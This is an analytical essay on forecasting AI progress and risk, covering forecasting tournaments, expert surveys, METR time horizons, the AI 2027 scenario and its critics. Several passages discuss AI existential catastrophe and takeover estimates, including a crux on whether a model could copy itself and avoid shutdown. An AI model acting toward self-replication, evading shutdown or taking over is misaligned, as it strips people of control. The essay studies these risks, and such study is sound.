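People with low forecasts often cited the poor record of AI predictions. One team mentioned Kurzweil's failed claims, and members of another thought Yudkowsky's views deserved little weight because he had been wrong before. A third team argued that even a generous reading of the base rate made the death of nearly everyone very unlikely. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, recalled that many of the others suspected recent AI progress was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. One person had thought it a mystery how an AI could ever understand causes, and McCluskey made progress with them by recommending the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

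People with high forecasts relied more on models of how AI might develop. They often argued that an AI of roughly human ability could redesign itself repeatedly. One forecaster guessed that another 5 to 15 orders of magnitude of computing power, or equally valuable improvements in algorithms, would let AI speed up AI research enough to start a feedback loop.

Both sides used more than one method, however. Forecasters with low estimates also asked how an AI would kill everyone. One team noted that two million people live in the Sahara and argued that an AI would gain little by hunting them down. Those with high estimates extended trends in computing power and pointed out that AI progress had recently outpaced experts' predictions.

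The base rates also had weaknesses. A list of failed AI predictions gives evidence about when AI will arrive but hardly any about what it will do. A base rate for human extinction is even stranger, because it will be zero for any forecaster alive to calculate it.

### Steinhardt's contest on AI test scores

The tournament's participants had a recent warning about forecasting AI. In 2021 the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt commissioned a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind to predict the best scores AI would reach on four tests, including MATH and MMLU, which Barnett and Besiroglu later used in their bet.

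| Test | Best score in 2021 | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 7% | 13% | 50% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 44% | 57% | 68% |

The forecasters had not expected AI to reach 52% on MATH until 2025. Steinhardt had thought that forecast surprisingly bold, but a Google model came within two points of it three years early. On a test of how well image classifiers resist deliberate tampering, AI did worse than they had forecast. Steinhardt found this worrying because it suggested that AI was becoming capable faster than it was becoming safe.

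A reader of *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt's review of the results, proposed a reference class that might have helped, namely how quickly scores rise after researchers publish a new test. On Lambada, an earlier language test, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year, almost exactly what then happened on MATH. The reader gave only this example and wanted someone to collect more. Still, the outside view did not necessarily fail, since the forecasters could have learned from earlier tests that such jumps happen.

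In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt admits that he and the experts he had spoken to also underestimated progress. He began recording his own forecasts. One team in the 2022 tournament cited the Hypermind results in its rationale, but most participants still underestimated progress on the same two tests.

### The 2025 check of near-term accuracy

By 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the probabilities each group had given to the AI results that occurred.

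| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test with long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The specialists' forecasts were better than the superforecasters' in every row, but the specialists still thought each of these results less likely than not. They were about as doubtful about the Olympiad as Christiano, who gave gold an 8% chance in his bet with Yudkowsky. The superforecasters had expected the first AI gold medal in 2035, and the specialists had expected it in 2030.

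Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology, where the specialists' errors were larger. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and specialists expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters predicted that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and specialists predicted 0.60 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million. The specialists expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Some of their advantage on AI may have come from a general optimism about new technology, although different specialists worked on the two subjects.

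Across all 38 questions, the institute found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between superforecasters and specialists. Both groups were far more accurate than a sample of the educated public, whose typical member would have ranked around the 3rd percentile of participants.

Individual forecasters could not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not clearly beat the trend rule.

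This result is awkward for both sides of the older argument, because neither specialists with detailed knowledge nor superforecasters with excellent records did better than someone extending past trends in a straight line. But a rule that does well over 38 mixed questions may fail on the ones about AI, where change was fastest.

### Newer surveys of experts

Forecasters have since come closer on some AI tests. In the survey that Epoch AI reviewed, the median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40% by the end of 2025. The actual best score was 40.7%. The median was again too low on a test of computer use, by 12.6 points, and on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, by 20 points. Both errors were smaller than the 37 points by which Steinhardt's forecasters underestimated the score on MATH.

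The institute's standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), makes new forecasts every month. Its first full report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), says the aim is to learn what different groups believe about AI's future and why. The respondents to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) were 277 experts (including 63 computer scientists and 60 economists), 58 superforecasters and about 1,000 members of the public.

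LEAP's questions cover more than test scores. In August and September 2025, the panel forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics. Levent Alpöge proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, with Anthropic's models in November 2026, as Aaronson reported, so the Forecasting Research Institute can now check those forecasts against a result. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* covers a later round on whether AI will speed up its own development, the mechanism Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about in 2008.

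Forecasters have disputed how the institute describes their answers. In February 2026 the institute published a round that included forecasts of when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, its own test of forecasting skill. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that "bullish" was the wrong word for the superforecasters' view and that the full report was more nuanced than the institute's blog post. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the answer.

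### Two months of structured disagreement

After the 2022 tournament, critics suspected that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the case for AI risk. The institute tested this with an adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents try to agree on what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 11 people sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, spent April and May 2023 working with 11 people concerned about it. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended or approved many of the concerned group.

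The sceptics began by reading essays by Karnofsky on why this century might be the most important in history. Everyone argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, they also held a video call with an opponent, and each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe before 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. (The researchers counted both extinction and a collapse lasting at least a million years as existential catastrophes.) These changes were small, and the debate contributed little to them. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates. Three did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, and a fourth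 because they had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived.

In surveys at the end, each side could accurately state the other's main arguments, so misunderstanding explains little of the gap. The two groups also agreed on more than their headline numbers suggest.

| Question | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
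| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI causes at least one of several very bad outcomes within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Both groups therefore expected very capable AI this century. The sceptics thought that it would take much longer to become dominant, that it was less likely to acquire goals that conflict with human survival, that killing everyone would remain hard even for an advanced AI, and that society would respond better.

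Participants and researchers proposed about 250 cruxes, mostly questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers should shift people's estimates of the risk. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that the answer would narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 1.2 points.

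This is partly because a consistent forecaster's current estimate must equal the average of their possible future estimates, weighted by how likely each is. Someone who puts the risk of a catastrophe at 0.1% can expect at most a 10% chance of later raising that estimate to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. So a sceptic who thinks a catastrophe very unlikely must also think it unlikely that anything by 2030 will prove them wrong.

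Rosenberg and colleagues trace the remaining disagreement to deeper assumptions. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to large mammals on most continents when a more intelligent species arrived. Both are outside views of a sort, and the study ended with the two groups still favouring different reference classes.

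The concerned group also trusted multi-step theoretical arguments more than the sceptics did. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* disagreed about what this meant. One thought it followed from the two positions, since anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, while a sceptic can simply point to the record. Another accepted this but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade proven forecasters is a strong sign that this one is wrong too. The reply has some force, but the sceptics qualified for the study by already putting the risk below 1%. Proven forecasters who started out undecided would have been a better test of the argument.

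### The case against extinction probabilities

In July 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that governments should ignore all such numbers. Their essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, considers three ways of justifying a probability:

1. From past cases. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of similar drivers, but AI-caused extinction has no usable reference class.
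2. From a tested model. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from physics, but nobody has a comparable model of how AI and society will develop.
3. From a forecaster's judgment. This deserves trust if the forecaster has a good record on similar questions, but no one has a record on events like human extinction.

The third step matters most here, because superforecasters do have a track record. A numerical example suggests why that record is little help. Suppose one forecaster gives a 0.1% chance to each of 100 unrelated disasters, another gives 1%, and none of them happens. That outcome is only about 2.5 times as likely under the first forecaster's probabilities as under the second's ((0.999 ÷ 0.99)¹⁰⁰), although the two differ tenfold on every question. The tournament's groups differed by less than tenfold on extinction, and nobody has 100 comparable questions to test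 them on.

Molly Hickman, a co-author of the tournament report who later worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*. She argued that numerical forecasts make people accountable, because others can see who keeps predicting AI progress correctly, and that such forecasts can be used alongside scenarios and other kinds of analysis. This is a good defence of forecasts about the next few years, but a weaker defence of extinction forecasts, since the institute's 2025 check found no link between short-run accuracy and any particular view of long-run risk.

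Another reader pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions on AI are unnecessary or would make things worse. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument undermines the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% as much as the specialists' 3%.

Others accept the diagnosis and look for ways to handle the uncertainty. The blogger titotal explains in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that more data would not help much, because a trend in deaths caused by present-day AI would probably imply a tiny risk but would describe the wrong technology. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) recommends that policymakers ask experts to express uncertainty in other ways in addition to a single probability.

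### Whether missed benchmarks discredit low estimates of extinction

The superforecasters were badly wrong about the speed of AI, but this does not show that they were wrong about the danger too, because speed is only one part of a forecast of extinction. The specialists gave each of the four AI results in the 2025 check between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying these ratios, as if the results were independent, favours the specialists on the pace of AI by a factor of about 65. But the same burst of progress produced all four results, so the real factor is much lower.

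After the tournament, the institute asked some participants to suppose that AGI would arrive by 2070. The median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who answered, and from 2% to 6% among the specialists. Judging by these answers, even if the missed benchmarks had convinced every superforecaster that AGI was coming by 2070, their median would have risen only to about 1%, half the specialists' estimate without that assumption.

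Greater confidence in advanced AI would have raised the later sceptics' forecast even less. They already gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at most mental work by 2100. Raising that to 100%, with nothing else changed, would increase their forecast from 0.12% to about 0.13%.

These calculations leave out timing. Several sceptics argued that 2100 was too soon for AI to become dangerous, and fast progress weakens that argument. There would also be much less time to make AGI safe if it arrived in 2030 rather than 2070. The benchmarks are hardly relevant to the sceptics' other reasons, such as the difficulty of killing people in remote places.

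One could instead distrust the superforecasters' judgment of AI altogether. The institute found no link between accuracy and views on risk, which counts against this. But it measured accuracy over all 38 questions, including those on hydrogen and nuclear weapons, so people who were right about AI in particular might still hold different views on risk from the rest. One reader noted that Samotsvety, a forecasting team with a strong record, gives higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. However, this is only one team, and the reader admitted noticing it partly because it agreed with their own view.

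The superforecasters' record doesn't support them either, because it comes from questions that mostly closed within two years. More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%. If he does say so, the superforecasters will have made another large mistake about timing, but their 1% chance of extinction given AGI will still be untested.

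## AI 2027, trend lines and the comparison with earlier technologies

The 2022 tournament asked for probabilities on separate questions, whereas Kokotajlo had tried to forecast AI in 2021 by writing a story, *What 2026 Looks Like*. He published it shortly after proposing that people stop saying "outside view". He described 2022, then described 2023 on the assumption that his account of 2022 had come true, and continued this way to 2026. The story was an inside view throughout, because he based each year on his picture of what companies would do with larger language models.

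### Checking a story written in 2021

Detailed stories are almost never entirely right, because small chances of error add up. In *What 2026 Looks Like*, Kokotajlo wrote that he expected the real world to diverge from his story quickly, and he kept some developments that struck him as implausible because he couldn't think of anything better. It is fairer to check a story's claims one at a time.

| Prediction | Date in the story | What happened |
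|---|---|---|
| Chatbots are popular but unreliable | By 2023 | ChatGPT came out in November 2022 |
| The largest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train | 2023 | GPT-4, released that year, cost over $100 million |
| The US restricts chip exports to China | Mid-2024 | Late 2022 |
| AI matches experts at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation | 2025 | Late 2022 |
| Developers turn language models into agents by rewarding them for completing tasks | 2025 | This had become standard practice by then |
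| AI-generated propaganda spreads widely | Throughout | Much less than he described |

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander lists the misses on chips, Diplomacy and propaganda but otherwise praises the story as astonishingly accurate. Alexander was by then working with Kokotajlo on a sequel, so he was not neutral, but the list supports much of the praise. Kokotajlo was right about how developers would build AI, though he expected the chip restrictions and the Diplomacy result more than a year later than they came. He was less accurate about AI's effect on society.

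Kokotajlo challenged critics to produce a story of their own from 2021 that was as detailed as his and more accurate. Hardly anyone had written one, so there are too few stories to compare, and nobody can tell how much of his success was luck.

### METR's time horizons

In 2025 forecasters got a trend line that seemed to measure what Kokotajlo had been describing. METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the researchers measure it as follows:

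1. They pay professionals to do more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software, and average the times of those who succeed.
2. They have the AI model attempt each task six times.
3. They fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task.
4. They read off the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures task difficulty, and AI usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person.

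| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |

Going from 2 seconds to 50 minutes in six years takes about 10.5 doublings, or one every seven months, which is the figure METR first reported. Growth then sped up. The LessWrong post *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1* reports that METR had estimated a doubling time of 165 days since 2023, and lowered the estimate to 131 days in January 2026 after adding more tasks.

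Even people who extrapolated the trend tended to guess too low. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026, which already allowed for some acceleration. Opus 4.6 had reached half that by February. In May, METR warned that its tasks could no longer reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November and includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that AI does worse when a task calls for judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people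 at grading philosophical arguments.

METR's trend describes tasks whose answers a computer can check. METR says that most real work is messier, and that its horizons are closer to what a new hire could do than to what an experienced employee could. To judge what a given horizon would let AI do in an office or a laboratory, a forecaster needs a view of how that work gets done.

### How AI 2027 extended the trend

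*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) continued the story from 2025 to the arrival of superintelligence. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI and founded the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, and the scenario drew on trends, war games and comments from experts. When it was published, its authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AGI, although their median forecasts were somewhat later. A forecast with a long tail of late dates has a median later than its most likely year.

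The forecast behind the scenario extended METR's trend roughly like this:

1. Start from the current time horizon and its recent doubling time.
2. Assume that each doubling may come faster than the one before, because someone who can manage a one-year project needs few new skills to manage a two-year one.
3. Choose the horizon at which AI could replace the best programmers at an AI company.
4. Allow for AI speeding up the research that produces better AI.
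5. Estimate how long people alone would take to get from automated programming to automated research, and divide by that speed-up.

AI 2027 goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence within 2027. A commenter on the AI newsletter Interconnects, who found the scenario aggressive but plausible, estimated that the last step would take perhaps five years. If AI programmers made research five times as fast, it would take one.

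Only the current horizon and its recent doubling time are measured. A simplified calculation shows how much the forecast's assumptions matter. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes in November 2025. For AI to manage tasks that take a person a working year, or 2,000 hours, that horizon would have to grow 375-fold, which is about 8.6 doublings.

| Assumption | Days needed | Date |
|---|---|---|
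| Every doubling takes 131 days | 1,120 | December 2028 |
| AI also doubles the pace of research once it can do month-long tasks | 888 | April 2028 |
| Each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, without the research speed-up | 778 | January 2028 |
| Shorter doublings and the research speed-up together | 657 | September 2027 |

The four dates span 15 months although every row uses the same data.

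### The curve that reached infinity

The blogger titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, went through the forecast's code and objected most to the assumption that each doubling takes less time than the last. In the example above, the first three doublings take 131, 118 and 106 days. Infinitely many doublings fit into 1,310 days, so the time horizon becomes infinite in June 2029.

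The starting point also matters surprisingly little on such a curve. If the horizon in November 2025 had been a thousand times shorter, about 19 seconds, AI would reach year-long tasks only 11 months later with shrinking doubling times, compared with more than three and a half years later with constant ones. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve and much less on what AI can currently do.

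METR's data gave little support for that shape. Its researchers had tried a hyperbolic curve, which also reaches infinity at a finite date, but an exponential fitted the results from 2019 to early 2025 much better. However, the argument that each doubling will take less time than the last is about long horizons, which no model had reached. Hanson and Yudkowsky had faced the same problem in 2008, when several curves fitted the past but led to different forecasts.

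Eli Lifland, who led the timelines work, released a revised model in June 2025. titotal thought it addressed some of the objections but that most still applied. The team replied that the least bad model available was worth publishing even if it was flawed, because it showed where the dates came from and gave others something to improve. In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the criticism but thought titotal sometimes demanded too close a fit with past data. *The practical value of flawed models* describes running the team's code with the chance of shrinking doubling times set to almost zero, because that assumption looked suspicious.

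The team eventually accepted much of this. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) list two "huge weaknesses" of forecasting from time horizons. Nobody knows which horizon, if any, would amount to automated coding, and people disagree strongly about whether the horizon's doublings should get faster. They now prefer to measure uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. If AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast, they estimate how long the extra 0.5 takes to double and extrapolate from that doubling time.

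The AI 2027 team's forecast dates moved later and then earlier again. By early 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" was late 2029. He uses the term for an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the median to mid-2028.

### Grading the predictions for 2025

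*Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. It concluded that measured progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised this figure to about 75% in July as more data came in.

| Measure | AI 2027 | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
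| OpenAI's annualised revenue in late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| OpenAI, or its fictional counterpart, is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

AI's score on the bug-fixing test started at 72% and rose 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13. The forecasters also had to correct an error in a time-horizon curve they had published. Real progress was 0.66 times as fast as the published curve implied, but 1.04 times as fast as the corrected one.

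The 65% average depends on which measures go into it. Second Thoughts, a newsletter on AI's effects, objected that the figure mostly reflected test scores and data centre construction, and that uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up research, had reached only 17% of the prediction. Lifland and Kokotajlo explain that they had lowered their estimate of uplift in early 2025, so their estimates for the end of the year were close to the scenario's starting point. Still, uplift is the most important measure for the scenario, because its rapid takeoff depends on it. A reply to Second Thoughts pointed out that AI companies' revenue had since exceeded the scenario's prediction.

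### Electricity as the reference class

Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* in the same month as *AI 2027*. They expected AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity and computers had. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with one big electric motor. The large gains came about four decades after the first power stations opened, once owners had rebuilt their factories around many small motors.

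*AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slide deck based on the essay, describes four stages through which a technology takes effect. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model. Companies turn it into products, such as code editors. Some people adopt those products early, for example to make simple apps. Organisations and habits adapt only after that. Each stage can delay the next, so a sudden improvement in AI need not cause a sudden change in the economy.

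The essay also claims that AI's abilities will improve more slowly than test scores suggest, because learning to do real work requires experience of it. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the essay's claims about ability and adoption, including that progress has strict "speed limits" and that advanced AI will spread slowly. The history of electricity is evidence about adoption, but it has little bearing on how capable AI can become because electric motors, unlike AI, were never expected to design better versions of themselves.

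The evidence from 2026 on AI ability is mixed. The best models now often finish software tasks that take a person a day or more, so any speed limit must lie beyond that level. But METR's results on judgment are what Narayanan and Kapoor would have predicted, and Kapoor told reporters he was not surprised by them.

Data from inside the AI companies also supports them. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with OpenAI's and Google's figures for the length of research tasks that AI completes 80% of the time at those companies. Estimates based on METR's measure were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, and those in *AI 2027* were more than 110 times both. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than either forecast implied. METR's tasks are unusually tidy, so a gap was to be expected, but the slower growth suggests that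 progress on tidy tasks carries over only partly to messy ones.

The record on adoption is also mixed. Revenue has grown faster than even *AI 2027* predicted, which is hard to reconcile with very slow adoption, but world output is still growing at about its old rate. According to a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan said he would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. The assistants of 2025 had trouble attracting users, as *AI 2027* had predicted. Those of late 2026 are closer to what Narayanan described, though they still need supervision. Eighteen months is too short to test a forecast about decades.

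*AI is Not Normal Technology* disputes the choice of reference class. It accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually, but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. Farming also spread gradually, yet it changed almost everything about human life.

The comparison with electricity has a more specific weakness as an answer to *AI 2027*, because the takeoff in that scenario begins inside one company, which can use its own models the day they are ready. Hospitals and factories could take 40 years to adopt AI without slowing the takeoff, unless research depends on what happens in them, as Narayanan and Kapoor think it does.

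### What the two camps agreed on

In November 2025 both groups wrote a joint article for Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI would be at least as important as the internet, and that it might still fail at routine tasks in 2029. They also agreed that AI with the full range of human abilities, if developed and deployed soon, would not be a normal technology, but that anything short of that would be.

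Because of this second agreement, the two sides disagree much less about reference classes than they appear to. Both would compare weaker AI to electricity and drop the comparison for AI that can do everything people can. They disagree about how soon that more capable AI will arrive, which can't be worked out from the history of electricity.

Kapoor and his co-authors also agreed that developers should be more open about their work, that outside auditors should check it, and that governments should build the capacity to follow it. They thought AI should not control critical systems on its own, and that governments should prevent any secret cycle of AI improving itself.

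### The forecast of November 2026

A year later, there was evidence that such a cycle might have begun. METR staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, interviewing employees and examining internal data. On 5 November 2026 they estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (between 1.5 and 2.8 times, at 95% confidence). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

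Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced much earlier dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They forecast when there would be a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning AI good enough that a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than only the best human ones. In August Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029. Now the whole team thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outdo top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

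They took METR's report to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. That put AI's contribution to research, which had been the scenario's least accurate prediction for 2025, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model.

They then estimated the date in several ways.

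| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend employees' own reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend recent growth in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Keep only runs of the full causal model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

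These results roughly separate the effect of new data from that of the causal model. Kokotajlo's earlier median was about the end of 2028. Extending the automation figures or the employees' reports moves it 6 to 14 months earlier, without assuming that AI will accelerate research any further. The full model, which does assume this, moves it roughly another 10 to 16 months earlier. The team's final forecast of 2027 is closer to most of the simple extrapolations than to the full model, so new data account for most of the change.

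The data depend partly on judgment, though. The 80% was a guess, the employees were judging their own productivity, and METR thought other causes had probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. Using the figure of 1.4 for all developers instead would lower AI's contribution to about 1.3, a far smaller departure from the August forecast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers.

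The team's use of its causal model also deserves some suspicion. The model had given the new observation less than a 4% chance, which is a reason to doubt the model, the observation or both. Lifland and colleagues discuss what may have gone wrong with the model but reach no firm conclusion. They kept only the runs that matched the new figure, which assumes the figure is right and leaves the model's structure unchanged. When they also required the runs to match an estimated speed-up of 1.2 in May, the predicted dates moved later again.

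Christiano has also changed his forecast. In early 2022 he gave transformative AI a 25% chance of arriving by 2040, but *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants development to pause. Mowshowitz also found many sceptics. Evidence should come soon, because the full model's median date for a superhuman AI researcher is less than three months away and such a system should be easy to notice.
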